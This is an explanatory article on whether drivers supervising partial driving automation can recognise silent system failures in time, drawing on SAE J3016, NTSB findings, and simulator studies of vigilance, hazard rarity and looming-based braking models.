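# Whether a driver can diagnose a system shortcoming while simultaneously reacting to a roadway hazard

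## What a driver supervising automation is asked to do

Partial driving automation, a feature of many new cars, steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for the rest of the driving. The driver watches both the road and the automation, ready to take over whenever the automation cannot handle a situation. These tasks rarely compete for the driver's attention on most journeys, because the road is clear and the automation works. They compete when the car fails to respond to a hazard, and the driver then has only a few seconds for both.

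A driver supervising partial automation might be travelling at 70 mph in the middle lane of a motorway at night, approaching a vehicle that has stopped in the same lane. The car holds its lane and speed and gives no warning. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that two fatal crashes in 2024 followed this pattern. The driver has to see the vehicle, judge that it is stationary and not merely slower, realise that the car is not going to brake, choose between braking and steering, and act. Ordinary driving involves all of these steps except realising that the car will not brake, because a car without automation never slows for traffic unless the driver slows it.

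Some arithmetic shows how tight the sequence is. Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if speeds and paths do not change: the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. At 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second, a stationary vehicle that comes into view at 150 metres is 4.8 seconds away. The driver cannot use all of that. A hard stop at 7 metres per second squared takes about 70 metres, so braking has to begin at least 2.2 seconds before the projected impact. The difference is the time budget, which runs from the first moment at which the driver could perceive the hazard or a warning to the last moment at which action can still avoid a crash. For a driver who brakes it is

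time budget = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

where *d* is the distance at which the hazard becomes visible, *v* the closing speed and *a* the deceleration. Here it comes to about 2.6 seconds. Swerving can start later, because moving a car two metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared takes roughly one second whatever its forward speed, but only if the next lane is empty, and checking the lane takes time too. The figures are illustrative. A driver who spends one second waiting to see whether the car will slow has used more than a third of the braking budget.

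### Levels 2 and 3

SAE International, an association of engineers that publishes technical standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition of the document known in the industry as J3016, defines these levels. At Level 2, or partial automation, a feature helps with both steering and speed while the driver supervises it constantly and steps in whenever necessary. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under defined conditions, and a human has to drive only after an alert or an "evident vehicle malfunction".

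SAE International's 2021 edition divides the real-time work of driving into six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, and it detects objects and events only as far as those two tasks require. The driver does the rest. A Level 3 feature does all six, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions its manufacturer designed it for, such as slow motorway traffic in fair weather.

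The SAE levels describe roles, and a driver who neglects the role still holds it. For example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car in front) is still the driver under the standard. Automatic emergency braking does not change the driver's role either. SAE International leaves it outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis.

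Level 2 matters most in practice. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes hands-free Level 2 systems spreading while carmakers retreat from Level 3. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series this year, S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class and EQS, and Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which falls on the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving but stays with the driver at Level 2.

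Buyers do not always hear about the duties that go with that liability. SAE Update (2022) noted that carmakers' advertising and websites commonly present Level 2 as a convenience that reduces stress and monotony, though the driver must still manage the other aspects of safe driving and monitor the system's performance. Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, puts the responsibility on design. He writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that the key, though "easier said than done", is making sure the human supervisor can intervene effectively when necessary.

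### Watching the road and watching the system

The 2018 edition of SAE International's J3016 treats monitoring the driving environment and monitoring the automation's performance as different activities. Monitoring the driving environment means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events on the road in real time, and preparing a response. The definition allows for brief lapses in attention, such as when drivers of ordinary cars look away to read a sign or tune a radio. Monitoring the automation's performance means evaluating whether the system is doing its part of the driving appropriately. The standard gives the example of a driver who verifies that adaptive cruise control is keeping a proper gap to the car in front through a curve.

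Watching for hazards and checking the cruise control rely on much of the same evidence, such as what the car in front is doing. But to check the cruise control, the driver must also compare what their own car is doing with what it should be doing by now, which requires some idea of how the automation normally behaves. A driver might see a stopped vehicle clearly and still be wrong about whether their own car is about to brake for it.

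SAE International uses "supervise" to mean all of the following together: monitoring the feature, responding when it acts inappropriately, and completing the rest of the driving. In its example, a driver notices that the cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes. Under the standard, the driver has supervised successfully by braking, without working out whether the radar lost the car ahead or the software picked the wrong target.

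Level 3 replaces monitoring with a weaker requirement that the J3016 standard calls receptivity, the ability to turn one's attention reliably to a signal when it arrives. For example, a person can hear a telephone ring without having monitored it. The Level 3 user may look away from the road but must respond to a takeover request, a signal from the car to resume control, which J3016 calls a "request to intervene". The user must also notice a vehicle failure that can be felt, such as a broken tie rod (part of the steering linkage) that pulls the car to one side, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. A Level 2 driver cannot rely on receptivity, because SAE International expects drivers to monitor both the road and the system, without waiting for an alert, even when using adaptive cruise control.

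The two levels make very different demands on the driver at the moment of failure. In one example from SAE International's 2021 text, a steering-assistance feature's camera develops a fault and can no longer detect lane markings reliably. A message appears on the centre console and the feature disengages at the same instant, so the driver must steer immediately. In the Level 3 example, a radar sensor fails, the car issues a takeover request, and the automation keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the user takes over. If the user never responds, some vehicles will stop in their lane. Those extra seconds are the main thing Level 3 adds for the person in the driving seat. The driver in the motorway scene gets neither a message nor extra time to take over.

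### Malfunctions, design limits and silent failures

The automation in that scene may not have "failed" in the sense used in SAE International's J3016. SAE defines a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving, and excludes momentary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that result from "inherent design limitations". A dead radar is therefore a system failure, but a cruise control that ignores a stopped car because its designers set it up that way is working to specification.

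Ford deliberately designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, the NTSB reports. Ford defines stationary vehicles as those the sensors have never registered as moving. It chose this limit to avoid false alarms. At long range and high speed, the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and braking hard for one of these endangers the traffic behind. Both braking and not braking therefore carry some risk of a crash. The owner's manual warns in general terms that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not mention the 65 mph rule, so drivers cannot learn of the limit from it.

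Below that speed the rule does not apply, but braking still depends on whether the sensor data provide enough evidence that the object is a hazard. If the evidence never reaches the threshold, the car does not brake, even though no component has broken and no rule forbids braking. An engineer would probably call this a design limit. To the driver, a broken radar, a software rule and an unmet threshold look identical, because in each case the car does not slow. The term "system shortcoming" covers all three, since it includes both malfunctions and situations that the system was never able to handle.

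A shortcoming becomes a silent failure when the system gives no warning of it. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study of Level 2 driving, describes the typical form. The automation keeps controlling the car without issuing a takeover request, although its internal representation no longer matches the road. Either it has not detected a hazard, or it has planned a path that conflicts with one. The researchers suggest that silent failures are likely to be more common at Level 2 than failures with a takeover request, although most experiments have studied the latter. They give no count, but their reasoning is sound, because a system cannot request a takeover for a hazard it has not detected.

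Wang and colleagues also distinguish hazards that are visible as they develop from hazards that are hidden at first. In one of their scenarios, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and the only advance clue is the parked vehicle, which is visible from about 70 metres. If the driver recognises the clue, the time budget starts at the parked vehicle. Otherwise, it starts when the pedestrian appears, which may leave little time to react.

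### Three meanings of "diagnose"

Whether a driver can diagnose a system shortcoming while reacting to a hazard depends on what counts as diagnosis. The term covers at least three tasks, and some are harder than others for a driver who has two or three seconds.

The least demanding task is failure recognition, which means realising that the automation is not dealing with the situation. On the motorway, this means thinking "it isn't braking". The driver doesn't need to know how the system works, only to sense that the car should have begun to slow by now.

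Identifying which function has failed requires more of the driver. The cruise control may have missed the stopped vehicle while the steering works perfectly, or the whole system may have switched itself off without the driver noticing. Explaining why it failed is even harder. The car might have been traveling above 65 mph and the obstacle had never moved, a sensor might have been dirty, or the camera might not have been able to make out an unlit shape. Much of the evidence for the cause is in software and recorded data that no driver can see from behind the wheel. Fault diagnosis, in the strict sense, means working out both which function has failed and why.

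The answer may well differ for recognition, identification and explanation. A driver might nearly always manage the first in time, sometimes the second, and almost never the third, so asking only whether drivers can "diagnose" the automation would give a muddled result.

A driver may not need to diagnose the system to avoid a crash. A driver who sees a stopped vehicle can brake for it, as in a car with no automation, without judging what the system was going to do. The 2018 edition of SAE International's J3016 gives a similar example, in which a faulty brake caliper pulls a Level 2 car slightly to the left whenever the brakes are applied. The driver sees the car leaving its lane and either corrects the steering or switches the automation off. Either response works even if the driver doesn't know about the caliper.

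Partly identifying the problem can still help in the moment. If the automation is steering towards a barrier, braking alone may not be enough, and the driver has to recognise at least that the steering is the problem. Understanding why it happened is mostly useful later, when the driver decides whether to switch the system on again and under what conditions. That decision is also part of the driver's job. The J3016 table of roles, as reproduced in the law firm Simmons Wavelength's guide *Level of Driving Automation*, makes the driver of a Level 1 feature responsible for judging when engaging it is appropriate, and a driver who does not know the system's limits is poorly placed to judge.

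### Why the failure and the hazard arrive together

One might expect the double task to be rare. Automation seldom fails, dangerous obstacles are uncommon, and the chance of both in the same few seconds ought to be tiny. For random malfunctions this is right. Suppose that a radar fails once in 10,000 hours of driving and that ten seconds pass before a warning appears, and suppose that a stopped vehicle blocks the lane once in 100 hours. If the two events are independent, the obstacle will fall inside the unwarned ten seconds about once in 360 million hours. (The rates are invented; the point is the order of magnitude.)

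Design limits differ because the hazard itself exposes the limit. If a cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph, that limit is present throughout a fast journey but makes no difference for nearly all of it. On an open road or behind moving traffic, the car drives just as it would without the limit, so the driver has nothing to notice until a stationary vehicle appears and reveals the shortcoming and the danger at the same time. With the invented rates above, that happens once in 100 hours of fast driving. The relevant probability is that the system will not respond *given* that there is a hazard, and this is close to one for a hazard beyond the design limit.

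A driver who has covered thousands of miles without incident has learned how the car handles moving traffic, but almost nothing about how it handles a stopped car when approaching at 70 mph.

Failure and hazard can also share a cause. Low sun washes out a camera image and dazzles the driver. Fog hides the road from both, and poor visibility of this kind is the subject of a US investigation into Tesla cars. Ford's manual, as quoted by the NTSB, warns of limited detection of "vehicles at night without tail lights", which drivers also notice late. Radar works better than a camera in fog and glare, but Ford's emergency braking uses combined camera and radar data and operates only at a high level of confidence. Company representatives told investigators that they would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary target at high speed in conditions such as darkness.

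The case for human supervision at Level 2 rests partly on the hope that driver and automation will miss different things, but bad visibility makes them more likely to miss the same things. It also gives the driver less time to react. If fog halves the distance at which the stopped vehicle comes into view, from 150 metres to 75, time to collision at first sight falls to 2.4 seconds, of which hard braking needs 2.2. Unless the driver has already lowered the set speed, that leaves about 0.2 seconds to see the vehicle, judge that it is stationary, realise that the car will not stop, and get a foot to the brake.

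## How supervising automation affects attention to the road

The driver has the full 2.6 seconds only if they are looking at the road when the stopped vehicle comes into view. Supervising partial automation makes this less likely. With nothing to do for long stretches, the driver becomes less vigilant and comes to rely on the car. The driver then fills the time with a phone or touchscreen, and looks at the road less often and more briefly. The evidence for these steps is uneven, and some of the best-known experiments took place in laboratories, with no road.

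### Why the eyes leave the road

Kotseruba and Tsotsos reviewed more than 175 behavioural studies in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) and concluded that a driver's task plays a large part in where they look. For example, drivers check the speedometer more often when they are prioritising a set speed than when they are prioritising following the car in front. Ordinary driving also requires drivers to keep looking at the lane as they steer, because the car would soon drift otherwise.

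Partial automation takes over steering and speed control, which removes two strong reasons for the driver to look ahead. The driver still has to watch for events that hardly ever happen. Skipping a look usually has no consequences, so the driver gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Psychologists define vigilance as the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long period, and call its decline with time the "vigilance decrement". *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prolonged passive monitoring lowers vigilance and slows takeovers. The evidence comes from a 2024 study by Biondi and colleagues, who tested for the decrement on real roads in cars with four partial automation systems.

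Researchers disagree about why vigilance declines. Some think drivers' minds wander because they have too little to do. Others think watching for rare events drains attention because it is hard work, even though it looks restful. The disagreement matters in practice because a small extra task should help an underloaded driver but harm an overloaded one.

### Complacency and its critics

The classic experiments on reliance come from aviation psychology. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a PC-based simulation for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

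Parasuraman and colleagues varied the routine's reliability. For some participants, it detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those with the changeable one, an effect the researchers called complacency. Because the constant condition included low reliability as well as high, steady behaviour itself seems to matter. A cruise control that treats moving traffic the same way for months is also very steady.

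When the participants had only the systems to monitor, however, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. Complacency therefore appeared when other tasks competed for their attention, and time spent with automation was not enough to produce it.

In theory, a Level 2 driver resembles the participants who only monitored, because watching is nearly the whole job. The 1993 result suggests that a person can do this well for half an hour. A driver who starts reading messages is closer to the participants with several tasks. The comparison probably overstates how well drivers notice failures, though, because an experimenter has to fit enough failures into a session to count the misses, while a driver may go months without one.

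"Complacency" is also a contestable word for what the experiment measured. It suggests carelessness, but a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was careless. Suppose a fault shows on a display for 10 seconds and an operator checks the display every 20 seconds. The operator will miss about half the faults, however conscientious they are. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how often faults occur, how serious a miss is, and what else needs attention. A researcher would need more than a detection rate to show complacency, because they would have to show that people check less often than they should.

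This defence is weaker for drivers, since missing a stopped vehicle can kill someone. Even so, drivers estimate the chance of a failure from their own experience, which may be thousands of uneventful miles, so checking rarely can seem reasonable to them. "Overreliance" is the safer term because it describes behaviour without requiring a claim about the driver's attitude. The NTSB uses it for operating an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations for which it was not designed.

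### Rare hazards

People also miss rare hazards when there is no automation to rely on, so trust in the machine cannot fully explain why drivers supervising automation miss them. The NTSB's report on the 2024 crashes summarises two relevant laboratory experiments. Wolfe and colleagues (2019) showed people short clips of driving scenes, half of which contained a hazard, and adjusted the length of the clips until viewers were right 80% of the time. Younger viewers needed about 250 milliseconds and older viewers about 450, so people who expect hazards can evidently recognise an obvious one in under half a second. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) included hazards in only 1% of scenes, observers missed 57% of the hazards.

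Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed data from the 2022 study's five online experiments. Participants watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and judged whether each showed a situation that needed an immediate response to avoid a collision. In four of the experiments, with 16 people each, hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% in the other. Participants missed roughly twice as many hazards in the 4% session. The fifth experiment compared 10% with 1%. Its 32 participants each saw 580 clips in the 1% condition, including about six hazards, so the 57% is based on fewer than 200 presentations of a hazard. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the direction of the effect is better supported because it appeared in all five experiments.

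Song and Wolfe found that rarity made people more likely to miss even the most dangerous hazards, as rated by 48 other drivers. In the experiment where participants learned after every clip whether they were right, rarity raised the miss rate by 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and by 12 points for the most dangerous quarter. People missed fewer of the dangerous hazards overall, but rarity still at least doubled the miss rate for them.

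Song and Wolfe think that rarity mainly affects how people decide, rather than how they look. When hazards seldom appear, people want stronger evidence before they call something a hazard. Some misses were accidental responses, since letting participants correct their answers shrank the effect of rarity for the most dangerous clips. In the fifth experiment, warning half of the participants about the effect beforehand did not reduce it. That is discouraging for any safety strategy that relies on telling drivers to stay alert.

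The effect was less than half as large when participants received no feedback on their answers. Drivers seldom learn about hazards they missed without harm, so the smaller effect may be closer to what happens in real driving. But emergencies on real roads are far rarer than one scene in a hundred, which suggests a larger effect.

Expectation seems to affect response speed as well as accuracy. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* compares two experiments in which a warning sounded as a hazard began. The mean response time was 0.28 seconds when every trial contained a hazard and 1.67 seconds when half did. The experiments differed in other ways, so hazard frequency may not explain the whole difference.

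None of these viewers was supervising automation, so applying the results to Level 2 requires a further inference. In an ordinary car, the driver brakes for slower traffic many times on a busy journey. Adaptive cruise control handles nearly all of these events, so the driver needs to respond much less often even though hazards are as frequent as before. If people demand more evidence as events become rarer, a supervising driver should be slower to conclude that a particular stopped vehicle requires them to respond.

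### From the laboratory to the road

Laboratory tasks can isolate causes in a way that motorway studies cannot, because an experimenter can change how often hazards appear or how reliable the automation is while holding everything else constant, and can repeat the event until there are enough misses to analyse. The experiments show that competing tasks and rare events can each lead people to miss things they are able to see.

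The laboratory figures, including the 57%, do not measure how often drivers miss stopped vehicles. A clip lasting a third of a second allows one look, whereas a vehicle 150 metres ahead stays in view for several seconds and grows larger as the car approaches. Someone pressing a key at home risks nothing by being wrong, and a fault on a simulated aircraft display looks nothing like a stationary car. These differences probably make the figures too pessimistic. The figures may also be too optimistic in some respects, because participants knew they were in a study and had little chance to form the habits of a driver who has used the same system every day for a year.

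Naturalistic studies, which record people on ordinary journeys, avoid the artificial task but cannot control other conditions. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando, Victor and Dozza studied visual time-sharing, which means looking back and forth between the road and something else. They extracted these sequences from eye-tracking recordings of routine manual and automated driving and modelled the glances on and off the car's path, partly to find out whether automation changes the pattern.

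That comparison is hard to make fairly. Azimi and colleagues note that drivers tend to take up secondary tasks when driving demands little of them. Drivers are also likely to switch automation on where driving is easy, such as on a clear motorway. Suppose a driver looks at a phone 10% of the time on town streets without automation and 20% of the time on motorways with it. The difference could come from the automation, the motorway, or both. To separate them, a researcher needs to observe the same drivers on similar roads with the system on and off, preferably over weeks, since their habits may change as they get used to the system.

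### What a long glance costs

In a 2006 driving simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, described in the NTSB report, drivers responded more slowly to hazards after longer glances away from the road. Participants drove manually and looked from time to time at a display inside the car. Hazards were infrequent and began only after the driver had looked back at the road, with a time to collision of about 2.5 seconds. Drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond after glances longer than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds. Collisions were more frequent after the longer glances, and none occurred after the shorter ones.

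The hazard appeared only after the driver's eyes were back on the road, so the extra half-second was not time lost to looking away. The delay probably arose because a driver returning from a long glance has to work out again where the other vehicles are and how they are moving. Long glances may also have coincided with more absorbing moments of the in-car task, which drivers were still thinking about, and the results do not rule this out.

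On a real road, the hazard can also appear during the glance, and then the two delays add up. Suppose the driver in the motorway example looks down just as the vehicle appears, with 4.8 seconds to impact, 2.2 of which are needed for hard braking.

| | Shorter glance | Longer glance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time looking away | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Response after looking back | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Total time used | 2.5 s | 3.6 s |
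| Time to collision when braking starts | 2.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Result of hard braking | Stops just in time | Hits the vehicle at over 45 mph |

The table is only an illustration, because its response times come from a different kind of hazard. In it, an extra 0.6 seconds of looking away leads to 1.1 seconds of lost time. The table also leaves out any time a Level 2 driver spends waiting to see whether the car will brake.

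A driver whose glances away from the road average 0.8 seconds may still look away for 2.5 seconds every few minutes. Longer glances are more likely to coincide with a hazard and leave less time to deal with it. A fair test of whether automation worsens attention therefore has to measure the longest glances as well as typical ones.

The kind of secondary task also affects attention to the road. In the research that Azimi and colleagues review, people doing visual tasks such as reading looked at the road less often than people doing auditory tasks, and their takeovers were slower and less stable. Unlike texting, a phone call leaves the driver's eyes free, but it can still take their mind off the road.

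### Can a small task help?

If monitoring fails because drivers have too little to do, giving them another task might improve it. Azimi and colleagues put 38 licensed drivers, averaging 28 years old, in a simulator that steered and controlled its own speed. The drivers either had no other task, held a conversation, or did a 2-back task, which meant listening to a series of items and noticing when one matched the item two places earlier. Each trial ended with a spoken request to take control, followed by either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped or a stopped or crashed vehicle in the left lane. Every driver did all six combinations of task and hazard.

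The type of hazard affected driving much more than the extra tasks did. With no extra task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first control input to clear the pedestrian and about 8.6 seconds to clear the vehicle. Conversation and the 2-back task changed these times by less than a second, and the changes were not statistically significant.

Surprisingly, drivers rated the trials with the 2-back task as less mentally demanding than the trials with no task, at about 2.7 against 3.9 when the hazard was a pedestrian. They also had fewer brief rises in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, with either task, and less activity in the front of the brain with some combinations of task and hazard. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive monitoring is strained and unfocused rather than restful. They argue that it may leave drivers less consistently ready to take over than a light, structured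 task would.

The data don't fully support that claim. The researchers suggest another explanation: drivers expecting a takeover may have neglected the extra task and watched the road. The number of skin-conductance responses fell, but the rate per minute did not differ significantly, so differences in trial length may account for part of the result. The main timing measure started with the driver's first action, so it left out any delay before that. The simulator recorded vehicle data only once a second, which is too coarse to detect the half-second differences in Horrey and Wickens's results.

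Another problem is that the pedestrian always came before the stopped vehicle, so practice could explain part of the faster response to the vehicle. Every trial also included a request to take over, so drivers never had to discover for themselves that the automation had missed something. Six takeovers in a session are also very different from months of uneventful commuting.

The 1993 flight simulation seems to show the opposite, since extra work made people worse at catching failures. But its manual tracking task needed the eyes and hands continuously, while the 2-back task used hearing and memory. A light spoken task may keep a driver alert, and a visual one may pull attention off the road. Neither study supports using a phone while supervising automation.

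### Looking without seeing

A driver can also face forward for the whole journey and still miss the hazard. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain why gaze is an incomplete guide to attention. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees at the centre of the visual field, so the eyes move to bring objects into it. But people can shift their attention without moving their eyes, and can look directly at an object without becoming aware of it.

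Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight because attention is on another activity. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the examples of drivers who "zone out" on familiar routes and drivers who miss hazards while talking to a passenger. They connect it to "looked but failed to see" crashes, in which a driver at a junction looks towards an approaching motorcycle, does not register it, and pulls out. These drivers are in full control of their cars and have a reason to look.

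Drivers who look away from the road can still see some of it with their peripheral vision. Experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone, but they respond slowly when a car ahead brakes suddenly. Detection also gets worse the further a target is from the point of gaze. A car 1.8 metres wide seen from 150 metres fills only about 0.7 degrees of the visual field. A driver looking at a touchscreen may therefore be aware of the lane and the general flow of traffic but not notice that a distant vehicle is stationary.

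Driver monitoring systems mostly estimate where the driver's eyes or head are pointing. This is useful because a driver who is looking down cannot study a vehicle far ahead. A camera can confirm that the driver's eyes are on a stopped vehicle, but not that the driver has noticed it.

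## How drivers recognise that the automation is not responding

To recognise a silent failure, the driver has to compare what the car is doing with what it should be doing by now. This is hard because the evidence is something that has not happened.

A working cruise control starts braking some time after a stopped vehicle comes into view. From 70 mph, a car that brakes gently, at 3.5 metres per second squared, needs about 140 metres to stop. If the stopped vehicle appears 150 metres ahead, the car would begin braking about 0.3 seconds later. A car that brakes more firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, needs only 98 metres and could wait 1.7 seconds. Until braking is due, a working car and a failing car behave identically, so the driver cannot tell from the absence of braking whether the system has failed.

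Few drivers know exactly when their own car would start braking. In an invented example, a driver is 95% sure that the car will brake, and thinks it is equally likely to start at any moment between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds after the vehicle appears. After 1.5 seconds without braking, the driver should still be 90% sure. Confidence drops below 50% only at about 2.4 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds of the braking budget. A driver who began with even odds would already be down to one in three after 1.5 seconds. Drivers don't calculate these odds on the road, but the example shows how two attentive drivers can watch the same car fail to brake and draw different conclusions.

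Drivers also feel the car brake. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2020), in *How do drivers respond to silent automation failures?*, cite earlier research in which the deceleration of adaptive cruise control prompted drivers to look back at the road. In a silent failure the car does not brake, so a driver who has looked away does not get that prompt.

### Looming and the build-up of evidence

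Looming, the growth of an object's image on the retina, is the main visual cue that a collision is coming. Researchers measure it as the rate at which the image is growing divided by its current size. Since the image of a distant object doubles in size when the distance halves, this works out as

looming ≈ *v*/*d* = 1 / time to collision

where *v* is the closing speed and *d* the distance. For the vehicle at 150 metres it is about 0.21 per second, meaning that the image is growing by 21% a second. By the time hard braking has to begin, 2.2 seconds before impact, it is about 0.45.

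Older research treated reaction time mainly as a property of the driver, which age or alertness could change. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues point to newer evidence that the timing of a response depends largely on how quickly the situation is developing. Their model belongs to a family called evidence-accumulation models, in which a driver gathers evidence of danger over time and acts when there is enough of it:

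d*A*/d*t* = *k* × (observed looming − expected looming) − *m* + noise

Here *A* is the evidence gathered so far, and the driver brakes when it reaches 1. The gain, *k*, sets how much each unit of unexpected looming counts. The term *m* stands for all other evidence for and against braking, such as the brake lights of the car in front. Because the noise is random, the same driver can respond at different times in identical situations.

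In a car without automation, the driver expects no looming from the car ahead, so all of it counts as evidence. A driver using adaptive cruise control expects some looming, because even a working system lets the gap shrink before it has finished slowing down, so only looming beyond that amount counts. This idea comes from predictive processing, a wider theory that *Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) applied to driving. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual input.

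Without the noise and *m*, the equation means that the driver brakes when the image is larger than expected by a fixed percentage, because adding up proportional growth over time gives total proportional growth. With *k* at 4.8, the value that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted to their drivers, that percentage is *e*^(1/4.8) − 1, or about 23%. The table applies this to the motorway example, comparing a driver who expects no help with one who expects the car to brake at 3.5 metres per second squared from the moment the vehicle appears.

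| Time since the vehicle appeared | Actual distance | Distance if the car had braked | Image growth since first sight | Image size beyond what a braking car would produce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 150 m | 150 m | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 s | 119 m | 120 m | 26% | 1.5% |
| 2.0 s | 87 m | 94 m | 72% | 8% |
| 2.6 s | 69 m | 80 m | 119% | 17% |
| 3.0 s | 56 m | 72 m | 167% | 28% |

The driver who expects no help reaches 23% after about 0.9 seconds and has plenty of room to stop. The driver who expects braking reaches it after about 2.8 seconds, slightly longer than the time available, and hits the vehicle at roughly 25 mph even with hard braking. Both drivers see the same thing and need the same amount of evidence, but for the first second the road looks almost exactly as it would if the car were braking. A driver who expected braking to start later would take even longer.

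These times are illustrative, because the gain comes from drivers who were following a moving van. A simpler model by Seppelt and Lee (2015), which Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used for comparison, gives a similar answer. In that model, the driver brakes 1.5 seconds after time to collision falls to 4 seconds. In the motorway example, this is 2.3 seconds after the vehicle appears.

### When adaptive cruise control ignores a braking van

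Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested these ideas with 49 drivers in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. The drivers followed a van at 100 km/h for about 25 minutes with ordinary cruise control, which held its speed whatever the van did. They then followed it for another 25 minutes with adaptive cruise control, which kept a gap of 2.5 seconds. The van braked six times in each drive. The adaptive cruise control did not respond to the third and sixth braking events and gave no warning. Because there was a barrier beside the single lane, drivers could avoid a collision only by braking.

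Drivers braked much later when adaptive cruise control failed than with ordinary cruise control. With either system, they braked sooner when the van slowed harder. In the fitted models, when the van slows at 3.5 metres per second squared, a driver brakes after about 2.8 seconds with ordinary cruise control and about 4.5 seconds with failed adaptive cruise control.

The researchers compared two explanations for the delay. In the looming prediction model, drivers respond late because they expect the system to brake. In the lower gain model, they have no expectations about the system, but supervising it has lowered their arousal, so they respond less strongly to looming. The fitted gain fell from 4.8 to 1.6, so the image has to grow by 87% instead of 23% before the driver brakes.

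These models have different implications for diagnosis. If the looming prediction model is right, recognising the failure is part of what makes the driver brake, because the driver is responding to the difference between what a working system would do and what this one is doing. Under the lower gain model, the driver responds slowly to the approaching van and need not think about the automation. The models also suggest different remedies, since better knowledge of the system's limits might correct a driver's expectations but would do little for drowsiness.

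The data do not settle which model is better. The lower gain model scored better on the Akaike information criterion (260.4 against 266.4), where lower scores are better and which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. It also reproduced more of the spread in drivers' response times. But the researchers had to refit its gain to the failures, whereas the looming prediction model predicted the average delay using only values from the ordinary cruise control drive. That is the more impressive result, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. The looming prediction model may have reproduced less of the spread because it assumes that every driver knows perfectly how the system brakes. The lower gain model also predicted that the delay would shrink clearly as the van braked harder. The results were in that direction, but the effect was not statistically significant.

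The researchers did not measure arousal, and a few minutes with the system may have been too short to reduce it. They acknowledge that both explanations could be true.

When asked afterwards what first alerted them to a failure, 27 of the 49 drivers said that the system had not handled the situation as they expected. One wrote that "the distance became shorter and the car didn't decelerate". Another 12 mentioned only that the van had come too close, nine had not noticed a failure, and one described a different fault. Drivers learned from the question that there had been a failure, so some may have worked out the explanation later. If the nine who noticed no failure braked in time, they avoided a collision without recognising that the automation had failed.

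### When the car drifts off its line

When the steering fails, the driver can see the car move away from its proper path without waiting to see whether it takes an expected action. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied such failures in a fixed simulator at the University of Leeds. Twenty staff and students supervised a car that steered itself round a bend at about 18 mph. Partway through each 15-second trial, the car began to steer slightly wrongly, and the participant could take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

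The researchers varied how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did not act, from about 2 seconds to nearly 20. Participants responded more slowly to gentler failures. For each additional second available, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond, which left about 0.36 seconds of extra margin. On the fitted line, they responded after about 1.1 seconds to a failure that left 2.2 seconds, and after about 2.7 seconds to one that left 4.7.

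Each extra second before the car reached the edge would have added a full second of margin if participants had reacted after a fixed time, and none if they had waited until the car was a fixed time from the edge. Their responses fell between these two patterns, which fits the idea that evidence builds up over time. A small steering error can add up to the same total as a large one if it lasts longer.

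Each participant did half of the 192 trials while listening for target letters and counting them. Although this task did not require looking, it reduced the time left at takeover by about 0.1 seconds and made response times about 10% more variable. Participants also turned the wheel about 12% less than they did without the task when the same time was left. These effects are small, and the first two are uncertain and could be close to zero. Still, the results suggest that mental load can weaken a response as well as delay it.

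About 61% of the variation in margin came from differences between trials by the same person, and 35% came from differences between people. Someone who responds to one failure with time to spare may respond late to the next, so a safety case cannot rest on choosing good drivers or on the average response.

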